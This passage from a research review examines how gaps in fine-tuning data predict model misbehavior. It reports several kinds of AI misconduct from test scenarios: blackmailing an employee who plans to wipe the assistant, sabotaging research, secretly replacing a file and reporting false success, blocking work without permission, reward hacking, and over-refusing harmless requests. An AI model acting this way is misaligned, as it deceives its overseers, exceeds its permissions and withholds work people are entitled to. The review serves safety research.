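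A count could have given warning of this habit if invention questions had their own label. If coconot were the only source of rejections and these occurred evenly across the data, only about 3 of the 250 invention questions would have a rejection and the other 247 would have ordinary answers. Finding almost no ordinary answers when 247 are expected is a very strong warning. But invention questions make up only about 0.03 percent of the data, and the schema of twelve task categories described earlier would not include a label for them. Open tagging might produce one, since 250 uses are well above the cutoff of 20 that Lu and colleagues applied, but their last clean-up step could then merge "invention question" with "false premise" because the two nearly always occur together.

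### Skewed combinations that are not empty

Most of the other habits that Murray and colleagues traced come from data that heavily favors one combination of attributes but includes some examples of others. For example, Tülu 3 tends to write code when a prompt uses elaborate vocabulary. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its data, with 85 percent of those uses in a single coding dataset. That leaves around 300 uses elsewhere, well above a minimum of 30 examples. TURF found 831 hits for formal vocabulary.

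A math dataset called numinamath, which makes up 6.8 percent of the fine-tuning data, created a similar link between LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and sympy, a Python library for algebra. LaTeX appears in 23 percent of numinamath's prompts but in only 0.07 percent of prompts in other math datasets, and 65 percent of numinamath's answers use sympy. Tülu 3 can't run sympy, so it sometimes invents the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary math questions without changing their meaning, the model used sympy 50 percent more often and got fewer answers right.

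By these figures, numinamath has almost 15,000 prompts with LaTeX. If sympy is equally common with and without LaTeX, about 5,000 of those prompts have answers that don't use sympy, so a developer who looked only for attribute combinations with no examples would see nothing wrong.

Tülu 3 also learned a harmless habit of using the phrase "I hope it is correct", which ends 93 percent of the answers to a certain kind of two-part math problem in its training data. The pattern covers more than 100,000 examples, but thousands still lack the phrase. Models trained without the phrase never used it. When Murray and colleagues varied the numbers of examples with and without the phrase, the rate at which the model used it changed with the mixture. The relative frequency of the two kinds of example therefore seems to predict this habit better than whether both are present.

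Changing only the format of a question can also show that a habit comes from a particular model's training data. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu's data-extraction tasks, which ask for very short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70 percent shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. The comparison model, Qwen2-7B, changed little, so the new format probably did not make the questions harder in general.

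Some bad habits come from bad examples in the data rather than from an imbalance. Tülu 3 sometimes answers a simple question with fiction because its data contain many such answers, including a story in reply to a parent who asked how to encourage a child to read. Counting attribute combinations would not identify these answers as mistakes, and adding more examples like them would make the habit worse.

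Murray and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimization and after reinforcement learning. Habits such as giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian generally persisted through the later stages, but became stronger or weaker with no clear pattern. They appeared in all three model sizes, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, most consistently in the smallest. A count of the fine-tuning data may therefore show which habits to look for without giving a good estimate of how often they will occur.

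*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that two training sets for guard models, which judge whether other models' answers are harmful, contain almost no answers that refuse a harmful prompt but still do harm. There were none among the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts in one set and 114 among the 43,074 in the other. Guards trained on these sets misjudged such answers more often than guards trained on broader data.

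### Starting from the data instead of the failure

All the Tülu cases start from a known failure, so they don't show how often a lopsided combination is harmless. Suppose Tülu's data contain 1,000 question formats as lopsided as the invention questions, and the model handles 990 of them correctly. A developer who checked the full list would investigate 99 harmless formats for every real problem. To measure the false alarm rate, researchers would have to list lopsided combinations before looking for failures, then test the model on both these and balanced combinations. SURF could be used for such a test, since it can generate prompts from any chosen attributes and judge the answers.

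Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, come closer to this because they chose the training data and the missing setting in advance. They fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 examples of behavior that is right in its context, such as choosing animals by sex for breeding or advising researchers to keep and share their data. Then they asked about a context where the same behavior would be wrong, such as hiring people or handling app users' private data. A third training set described risky feats by animals and soldiers, and they paired it with test questions about people's physical safety.

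The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from one of the models, Qwen3-8B, as judged by another language model.

| Test questions | Before fine-tuning | After animal breeding | After research data | After risky feats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 1.6 | 29.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 3.1 |
| Physical safety | 6.3 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 17.0 |

None of the three test contexts occurs in any of the three training sets, so a list of missing contexts would flag all nine pairings of training set and test context. Only the three matched pairs show a large increase after fine-tuning. Absence from the fine-tuning data is therefore a poor predictor by itself, and a developer also needs to know which missing contexts resemble the training examples. Resemblance is harmful here, unlike in the program-writing tasks, because it leads the model to copy the wrong behavior.

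The resemblance extends beyond shared words. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the rate of misaligned answers, but it remained well above the original rate. In the models' activations, the test questions were about as similar to the training questions as the training questions were to each other. Reducing this similarity during fine-tuning lowered misalignment in most settings. A developer could measure the similarity before training, though Bakman and colleagues did not test whether measuring it would identify the dangerous contexts in a long list.

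Adding examples from the missing context worked far better than adding general safety data. On the privacy task, 50 good examples from that context brought misalignment back to its original rate, while as many as 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce it. The 50 examples made up just under 5 percent of the enlarged training set, which is within the range that corrected the game-playing agents described earlier.

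Bakman and colleagues designed the test questions to mirror the training examples, which makes failures more likely than for an arbitrary gap in the training data. They also found a weaker version of the problem in Dolly, an existing instruction dataset. They selected 391 Dolly examples that compare options and choose one, such as a question about which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. Training on these increased unfair judgments about groups of people more than training on 391 random Dolly examples did.

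Bakman and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict a model's alignment by inspecting its training data alone. Their results support this for the usual practice of filtering out bad examples, since every training example was appropriate in its context. The results are weaker evidence against comparing the data with the contexts in which the model will be used, but as they point out, finding the vulnerable contexts in advance is still difficult.

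### Patterns that never vary in training

When every example in a training set shares a feature, such as the same system prompt, the absence of that feature is a missing level, and the data can't show whether a behavior should continue without it. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can keep a learned trait from carrying over to conversations that lack the prompt. In a deliberately simple experiment, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* gave identical questions two different formatting tags, and reinforcement learning with one tag reduced performance with the other to zero.

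Some developers use this effect on purpose through inoculation prompting. They add an instruction that requests an unwanted trait to the training examples that show it, then remove the instruction when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that the model may learn to show the trait only when the context triggers it. The method relies on the training data having no examples of the unwanted trait without the instruction. But if every example has the instruction, the data also has no examples of the wanted behavior without it.

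Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested how well this contains the trait. They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples, under the fixed system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten models called themselves Hitler in at most 1 percent of answers, compared with 31 percent for models trained without the instruction. With the training prompt, the rate was close to 100 percent. Some models also called themselves Hitler under a prompt to be funny when roleplaying, or even under one telling them never to adopt unexpected characters. A different training prompt contained the trait much better, so the size of this effect is hard to generalize.

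The same problem arises when only part of the data has the pattern. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, which left no examples of good behavior in a coding format. After training on a mixture with 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When a system prompt required the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3 percent. Standard tests would have missed this because they used the chat format that the good examples covered. With a list of missing combinations, the developer would have known which test to run.

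In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) ran six experiments in which 95 percent of the training examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and 5 percent were "clean", showing only the wanted one. To make up for the shortage of clean examples, they repeated them until they made up 25 percent of training. They gave the clean examples a variety of ordinary prompts and kept the inoculation prompt on the rest. On average, the resulting models kept more of the wanted trait and showed less of the unwanted one than models trained with the inoculation prompt on every example. The advantage shrank but remained when the comparison models saw the same examples equally often, so part of it came from the prompts used with the clean examples.

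The repeated 5 percent suppressed the unwanted trait about as well as 25 or 50 percent distinct clean examples did without repetition. This was surprising because the image experiments suggested that extra copies of covered combinations add little. However, these clean examples had varied prompts and supplied a contrast that the rest of the data lacked.

Labelling errors could undo much of the benefit. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues put mixed examples under the ordinary prompts, as a developer might by mistake, the unwanted trait appeared much more often. Leaving clean examples under the inoculation prompt had little effect. A developer filling this kind of gap should therefore discard doubtful examples, even if that leaves only a few.

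It is also hard to predict which prompts will bring back a suppressed trait. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that similarity in wording to the training prompt only partly predicts this, and that prompts are more likely to bring the trait back when they produce activations similar to those from the training prompt. Attributes based on what a person can read in a conversation would miss some of these triggers.

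## Refusals and good conduct in settings that safety training left out

Developers mostly teach assistants to refuse by showing them written refusals, but assistants now also click buttons, guide robots and edit files. A safety dataset with no refusals in these settings has the same gap as the opening example, a combination of attributes that never appears in the data. Recent experiments show how models behave when they meet such a combination, and in the best of these experiments the researchers chose which combination to leave out.

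### The same request in two forms

Vision-language models can answer some questions about an image by giving the coordinates of a point or box in it. Another program may act on those coordinates before anyone reads them, for example by clicking there or steering a robot towards that place. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models refuse harmful requests for a location as often as harmful requests for a written answer.

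They made 15,401 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair have the same image and harmful goal, but they ask for the answer in different forms. One pair asks which object to put on a fast conveyor belt so that it rolls off and hits someone. A model refused to answer this in writing but returned a box around an object when asked for a location. Of the pairs, 659 concern direct harm such as drug use or theft, 14,578 ask the model to pick out a person by a stereotype, and 164 concern injuries or damage that a robot could cause.

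The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Direct harm, written | Direct harm, location | Stereotypes, written | Stereotypes, location | Robot safety, written | Robot safety, location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94 | 74 | 89 | 41 | 86 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57 | 8 | 73 | 5 | 27 | 4 |
| Molmo2-8B | 45 | 2 | 42 | 22 | 40 | 12 |
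| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78 | 10 | 89 | 15 | 46 | 5 |
| VisionReasoner-7B | 41 | 4 | 86 | 1 | 20 | 3 |

All fifteen comparisons show a gap in the same direction, and the average gap ranges from 31 to 59 percentage points across request types. The true gap may be larger, because the language model that judged the answers counted an empty answer, or a box around something irrelevant, as a refusal. This made a model that failed to find the target look safer than it was.

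A model that must answer in coordinates has no obvious way to refuse, which might explain the gap. To check this, Shayegani and colleagues used a system prompt that told models to refuse harmful requests and gave them dummy coordinates to return when refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then refused 68 to 88 percent of location requests, but none of the other models they tested this way reached 40 percent on any type. The prompt also made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse 44 percent of a set of harmless written questions that it had always answered before.

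The models do sometimes identify the harm. VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning supported refusal on 64.5 percent of the stereotype requests, but the final answer still marked someone in over 99 percent of cases.

Nobody has counted the refusals in these five models' training data, so the comparison shows only that models fail in a setting where such refusals are probably scarce. The training experiments in the same paper are much stronger evidence.

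### Leaving out one box at a time

Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an already post-trained model, on a small dataset and on versions of it with parts removed. Two of these versions kept safety examples in only one form. The table shows how many examples each had. "Sensitive" requests are harmless requests on subjects close to those of the harmful ones.

| Training examples | Both forms | Written safety data only | Location safety data only |
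|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, written | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Harmful, location | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Sensitive, written | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Sensitive, location | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Ordinary objects, location | 1,548 | 1,548 | 1,548 |

The version with only written safety data closely matches the opening example, except that it has requests for a location instead of tasks with tools. The next table shows the percentage of test requests the model refused after each kind of training.

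| Test requests | Before training | Both forms | Written only | Location only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm, written | 78.0 | 92.9 | 86.5 | 95.6 |
| Direct harm, location | 9.7 | 96.5 | 1.8 | 94.2 |
| Stereotypes, written | 88.8 | 93.0 | 88.3 | 96.3 |
| Stereotypes, location | 15.0 | 92.8 | 0.0 | 91.7 |
| Robot safety, written | 45.7 | 79.9 | 63.4 | 84.8 |
| Robot safety, location | 4.9 | 68.9 | 3.0 | 71.3 |
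| Harmless but alarming, written | 15.3 | 24.7 | 27.3 | 55.0 |

Training on written safety data made the model safer in writing but less safe when asked for locations. It refused about 64 of the 659 location requests involving direct harm before training and only 12 afterwards. Correct composition would have raised the number of refusals, and a return to earlier habits would have left it about the same. Only reliance on a correlated attribute predicts a fall, because the model gave a location for all 1,548 location requests in the training data.

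The results for the other two types are less clear. The written refusals included no stereotype requests, so the data lacked more than one combination for stereotypes. On robot safety, refusals fell from about 8 to 5, which could be chance.

The written-only data also contained 20 refusals, compared with 100 in the location-only data. Shayegani and colleagues point out that 20 were enough to raise refusals of written requests, so the model did learn from them. But 100 or 1,000 written refusals might still have carried over to locations.

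Refusal spread easily in the other direction. The model trained only on location refusals also refused more written requests of all three types, and did so more often than the model trained on both forms. Each dataset lacks harmful requests in one form, but one model refused almost none of the requests in its missing form, while the other refused over 80 percent. A simple count would miss this difference because it would score the two gaps alike.

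The direction may be only part of the reason, because the two cases also differ in other ways. The model already refused most harmful written requests before this training, and the location-only data had no written requests, so that data did not train the model to comply in writing. Written requests were a missing level in the location-only data, whereas the written-only data had a missing combination surrounded by examples of compliance. This fits the experiment by Nawal and colleagues, where refusal spread to tools in three models after fine-tuning without tool calls. Omitting a setting from safety data entirely may therefore be less dangerous than including only examples of compliance in it, although the evidence comes from a handful of small fine-tuning runs.

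Omitting written requests made the model over-refuse. It refused 55 percent of harmless written requests that looked alarming, up from 15 percent. In another version of the training, which had 300 location refusals and no written ones but kept the 1,000 harmless written examples, the model refused 27 percent of the alarming-looking requests. This suggests that the harmless written examples would have prevented much of the over-refusal, though the comparison is not exact because the refusals in that version also had a different format.

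Two more versions left harmless boxes empty. When Shayegani and colleagues removed all the sensitive examples, the model refused all 300 harmless requests to locate a person and 91 percent of the alarming written requests, but it still found ordinary objects as well as before. In these data a sensitive subject always came with a refusal, much as alarming wording did in the earlier calculation with two examples. When they instead removed every harmless location request, sensitive or ordinary, the model mostly stopped giving locations, and its success rate on ordinary objects fell from 65.5 to 6.7 percent.

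An analyst with the counts could have predicted each failure's direction from the training examples in the neighboring boxes. A list of empty boxes would not have been enough, because an empty box led to compliance in one case and refusal in another.

Missing subjects did much less damage than missing forms. After training only on direct harm, the model refused 73 percent of requests to locate someone by a stereotype, up from 15 percent before training. After training only on stereotypes, it refused 79 percent of location requests for direct harm, up from 10 percent. None of the training data concerned robot safety. On that subject, the model refused 83 percent of location requests after training on direct harm, 26 percent after training on stereotypes, and 69 percent after training on both. Adding stereotypes to the direct-harm data thus apparently made the model worse on robot safety, perhaps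 because robot accidents resemble direct harm more than stereotyping.

This is the closest test so far of whether a gap in safety data causes failures in that gap, but it covers only a few attribute combinations in one 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on roughly 3,000 examples. It doesn't show how well counting examples would rank hundreds of gaps in a full post-training set.

### Claude 4 and the tests with tools

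Anthropic found a similar gap in its own training. As mentioned at the start, Claude 4's harmlessness training was almost entirely chat, and the models sometimes behaved very badly in tests with tools. In one fictional test, the assistant has access to a company's email and learns that an employee who plans to wipe the assistant is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the employee. Other tests offer the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

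Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, training in skills such as coding might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have left out some settings, where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the third is largely responsible. On this account, the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it with an AI that behaves like many AIs in science fiction.

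Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had slipped out of the character that safety training gave it. But the model may also have relied on a correlated attribute. If the assistant was called Claude throughout safety training, the model could have learned to associate good conduct with that name.

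A better test is to change what the model learns before post-training and keep the post-training data the same. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens (word pieces) of invented stories about AIs that behave well, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories, even though the stories did not involve blackmail or resemble the tests. A larger set of stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The fine-tuning data still left out settings like those in the tests, but the model behaved better in them, as one would expect if pretrained habits fill gaps. The stories could also have taught good conduct directly, so the two explanations are hard to separate completely.

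The third piece of evidence is that misconduct fell during further reinforcement learning, even in a model that had seen none of the new documents. If post-training had caused the misconduct, more post-training should have increased it. However, this run used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it is evidence against the idea that harmlessness training rewarded blackmail, but provides little evidence about whether training in coding or other skills contributed.

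To fill the gap, Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions to their existing harmful chat requests, though the tools were never useful for the request. They also made the system prompts longer and more varied, and some described a situation in which helping might seem acceptable. Models trained partly on these versions improved faster on the misconduct tests. *Teaching Claude Why* calls the reduction in misconduct substantial in its introduction and small but significant in its detailed results. Because the tools and the system prompts changed together, the improvement can't be credited to the tools alone.

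Counting attributes could easily exaggerate what adding tool definitions achieved. The combination "harmful request, tools available" would go from almost no examples to many, but the assistant never had to decide whether to use a tool to do harm, and no example put it in a dilemma of its own. Separate attributes for whether tools are available, whether the task needs them and whether the assistant is acting on its own would show that much of the gap remained.

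### Good conduct without filling the gap

The strongest evidence against counting gaps comes from the same work. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios that closely resembled the misconduct tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts cut its average misconduct on three tests only from 22 to 15 percent, even though few developers could fill a gap so precisely.

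They then tried conversations that did not fill the gap. In each, a user faces a difficult ethical choice, such as whether to get around a rule for a good cause, and the assistant gives advice. The assistant has no tools and nothing to gain or lose.

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
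| Near-copies, good behavior with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

The advice data reduced misconduct to zero according to the introduction, or to about 1 percent judging by the detailed results. Either way, it worked as well as 28 times as much data from inside the gap. The model trained on advice also behaved better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on near-copies.

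The last two rows are the hardest to explain by counting attribute combinations. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. Skipping the rewrite raised misconduct from about 1 to 19 percent. The conversations had the same kinds of users, subjects and format either way, so the two datasets have the same coverage by any ordinary set of attributes.

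A defender of counting missing combinations could reply that the attribute list was too short. If it had included "the answer explains its ethical reasons", the first set of near-copies would have had a gap and the advice data would not. This attribute may be useful in future, but nobody had proposed it before seeing the results, and any failure could be explained as a gap if attributes can be freely added afterwards.

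A gap can also predict where a model fails even if filling it is not the best repair. Claude 4's safety data lacked tools, and the misconduct appeared in tests with tools. If developers had counted combinations beforehand, they would have had a reason to run such tests before release. But like the Tülu cases, this one started from a known failure, so it doesn't show that a count would have distinguished this gap from the others.

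Filling a gap in the training data too narrowly can hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the broader methods. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

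The gap may have affected the reward signal too. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting near-copies by the scores of the preference model used for reinforcement learning, which worked even worse than just removing misconduct. They suspect that the preference model, like Claude, scored conduct poorly in this setting. This resembles the earlier calculation, in which chat comparisons left the value of refusing with tools undetermined, but Kutasov and colleagues don't report how many comparisons from this setting the preference model was trained on.

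Broader methods have not made newer models reliable in every setting. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) put twelve models in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the assistant had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of those it acted secretly, for instance by replacing a file so that the experiment did nothing and then reporting success. Anthropic has applied its new training methods since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0 percent on the older tests. In the new scenario, the four Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 never interfered secretly, but in 28 of 80 runs they blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team.

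Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by testing them on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary use and do not rank the models. They didn't compare the scenarios with any training data. The models may have lacked relevant examples, or may have applied a lesson about ethical conduct more boldly than their developers intended.

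### Chat training that fixed only chat

Training on chat data alone does not always carry over to other settings as training on the advice data did. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat to get a high score. The cheating led to broader misconduct, including attempts at sabotage. After standard safety training with chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but kept misbehaving in tasks where it acted as an agent. Using more varied prompts in the safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

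This is sometimes called context-dependent misalignment, and the usual chat tests miss it, as they did with the insecure-code models described earlier. It's not obvious why ordinary chat training failed here when advice conversations succeeded with Claude Sonnet 4. One difference is that this model had been rewarded for cheating while working as an agent, so safety training had to undo a learned habit as well as supply a missing one. Another is that advice about ethical choices may resemble the misconduct tests more than ordinary harmful requests do. Testing both kinds of chat data on the same model could help decide between these explanations.

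A third experiment shows how much a few examples from the right setting can do. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained a computer-use agent, a model that sees a screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. They started with Qwen3.5-9B and used three kinds of recordings:

- 2,199 of ordinary tasks done successfully
- 460 of ordinary tasks done safely despite a hazard on the screen, such as a fake website
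- 81 of refusals, where the goal was harmful or there was no safe way to reach it

They then left out one kind at a time, keeping the number of training steps the same. One benchmark measures how often the agent completes ordinary tasks. The other measures how often it avoids a harmful result when given instructions that sound harmless but can lead to harm in the situation on the screen.

| Training data | Ordinary tasks completed | Harm avoided |
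|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Removing the 81 refusals, 3 percent of the full dataset, cut harm avoidance from 66.3 to 13.0 percent. Kang and colleagues argue that training only on completed tasks never showed the agent when to stop, not that the original model was unable to refuse. The large effect of so few examples fits the earlier evidence from games, where revealing examples could correct a wrong goal even when they made up only a few percent of the data.

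The benchmark doesn't distinguish deliberate refusals from safe solutions or ordinary failures. An agent that got stuck halfway through a harmful task would count as avoiding the harm. The refusals hardly affected success on ordinary tasks, so the agent didn't simply stop working. But it may have refused some requests it could have completed safely.

The 460 hazard recordings helped far less than refusals of harmful goals, which is hard to explain by counting attribute combinations. Like the benchmark, the recordings combine a harmless instruction with danger on the screen, so they match it more closely on those two attributes than the refusals do. The specific dangers may have differed from the benchmark's, or the benchmark may reward stopping more than finding a safe way to continue. The recordings were still worth including, because when Kang and colleagues replaced them with additional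 refusals, the agent avoided harm about as often but completed 6.5 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks.

### When more variety could backfire

Most of these experiments support more varied safety training. One worry with reinforcement learning is that variety may turn the model into a reward seeker, which works out what the grader rewards and does that, whether or not the developers or users want it.

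Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward seeking.

Suppose training lasts for 10,000 rounds, divided evenly among different kinds of task. A habit that helps in only one kind of task can be reinforced about 1,000 times if there are 10 kinds, but only about 10 times if there are 1,000. A habit of asking what the grader wants can be reinforced in all 10,000 rounds in both cases, so variety gives it an advantage over the narrow habits.

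*Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a simplified mathematical model, reached a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward seeking could win even if it was very rare at first, provided that the training was varied enough. The boundary between winning and losing was close to a straight line when initial frequency and training variety were plotted on logarithmic scales, so multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor could offset each tenfold drop in initial frequency.

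Good conduct can also be a general strategy. An assistant that tries to do what its developers intended would be reinforced in every kind of task, as long as the grader rewards what they intended. The two strategies lead to different behavior where the grader is wrong. Adding tasks from a neglected setting is therefore riskier if the reward model never learned to judge that setting, as Kutasov and colleagues suspected of theirs. In that case, the reward model needs to be trained on the missing comparisons before the assistant is trained on the missing tasks.

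There is little direct evidence on how large this risk is. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader and some other authority favored different actions. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both tests compare amounts of training, so neither shows whether variety in the training matters.

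The safety experiments don't settle it either. More varied harmlessness training improved Claude's conduct in the misconduct tests, but those tests don't measure whether a model is trying to please its grader. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating. Developers can avoid part of the problem by filling gaps with demonstrations, as Shayegani and colleagues and Kang and colleagues did. When Kang and colleagues followed their demonstrations with reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks alone, harm avoidance fell only from 66.3 to 64.3 percent, while success on ordinary tasks rose from 49.7 to 54.2 percent.

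## Other ways to forecast misbehavior from training data

Some failures come from what the training data contain rather than what they leave out. Researchers can forecast these failures before training in several ways, and counting missing combinations is worth the labelling effort only if it predicts something those methods miss.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Betley and colleagues found it by accident in models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code. Others have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder music.

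A list of gaps would not have shown where this failure would occur. A dataset of insecure code covers only programming, so the list would include every other subject, such as cooking, medicine and history, just as it would for a dataset of secure code. Labelling each answer as secure or insecure would show that secure answers are missing, but that gap concerns code, and the surprising failures occur outside code.

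Small details of the data can also change the outcome. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that this effect depended largely on a difference in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could again misalign and realign the models in repeated cycles. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which of eight behaviors changed, so a developer could not use a forecast of the overall rate to decide what to test.

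### Forecasting from a reading of the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of forecasting so far. A forecaster sees the data first and has to predict the failure, whereas Murray and colleagues' program TURF starts from a known failure and searches for its source. A typical question is whether fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on a certain set of business advice will make it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users when they are wrong. The benchmark has over 5,000 such questions, built from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure.

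Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one subtle fault in one field. In the finance set, for instance, the assistant predicts exact returns without expressing doubt. Chen and colleagues kept only examples that a monitoring model would not flag as unsafe. Six more datasets contain correct answers about subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two real post-training collections, Dolci and UltraChat, and 0 to 50 percent of their examples are faulty.

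To measure each kind of failure, Chen and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option each, and had the model answer every question 20 times before and after fine-tuning. A failure counts as having emerged if the increase in misaligned choices is statistically significant and also satisfies

$$\Delta > \hat{\mu} + K\hat{\sigma}$$

where $\Delta$ is the increase, and $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the average and standard deviation of the change when the same model trains on the six harmless datasets. Chen and colleagues set $K$ separately for each model so that harmless data would rarely count as a failure. If harmless training raises a model's score by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and $K$ is 2, the increase must exceed 1.5 points.

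Their forecaster combines four signals in a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

- how often this kind of failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how coherently the dataset pushes a model toward this failure
- how strongly it pushes toward any of the 16 failures
- how often the model already chose the misaligned option before fine-tuning

For the second signal, GPT-5 searches the dataset and writes a report on any corrupting patterns. A language model then scores the report for each kind of failure. The third signal is the highest of those scores. It correlates at 0.79 with the number of failures that emerge, and the regression relies on it far more than on the second signal.

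Chen and colleagues fitted the regression on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, using datasets held out from the fitting. Failures occurred in 95 of the 426 test cases.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, asked about itself | 0.45 |
| 17 frontier models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned to make forecasts | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.79 |
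| Regression on the four signals | 0.80 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the regression did, but its probabilities were poor. Their average squared error was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the regression and about 0.173 for giving every case the same 22 percent chance of failure.

The 426 test cases come from only nine datasets, six of them versions of UltraChat, and the most influential signal has the same value for every kind of failure in a dataset. The regression could therefore do well mainly by separating bad datasets from good ones and common failures from rare ones, rather than by predicting which failures a particular dataset will cause. Repeating the test with other random splits of the models and datasets also gave an AUROC of about 0.80, so the figure doesn't depend on one lucky split.

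The benefit of using the forecasts to clean data was less certain. Chen and colleagues had a classifier read the forecasts and delete suspicious examples from 1,000 UltraChat conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, training on the remaining data added the least misalignment, or tied for the least, in all four models tested. Results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, filtering reduced the added misalignment from 0.13 to 0.09 on the audit's scale, but the margins of error overlapped.

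This approach would probably miss the failure in the report's opening example. Every conversation in that example is a proper refusal or a properly completed task, so an auditor looking for corrupting patterns would find none. The benchmark also counts only failures that become more common after training. If a model complied with harmful tool requests before safety training and still does afterwards, the benchmark doesn't count this, even though the safety training has failed.

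### Datasets that surprise their readers

A forecaster that reads the data also depends on the data containing some visible sign of the problem. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for datasets that give as little sign as possible. Their programs generated or selected sets of about 150 conversations, fine-tuned a small model on each set, and looked for sets that seemed ordinary but caused one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or recommending drunk driving. They collected 6,575 datasets. In one, the conversations are everyday questions and answers with no hint of distress, but the trained model apologizes repeatedly when criticized.

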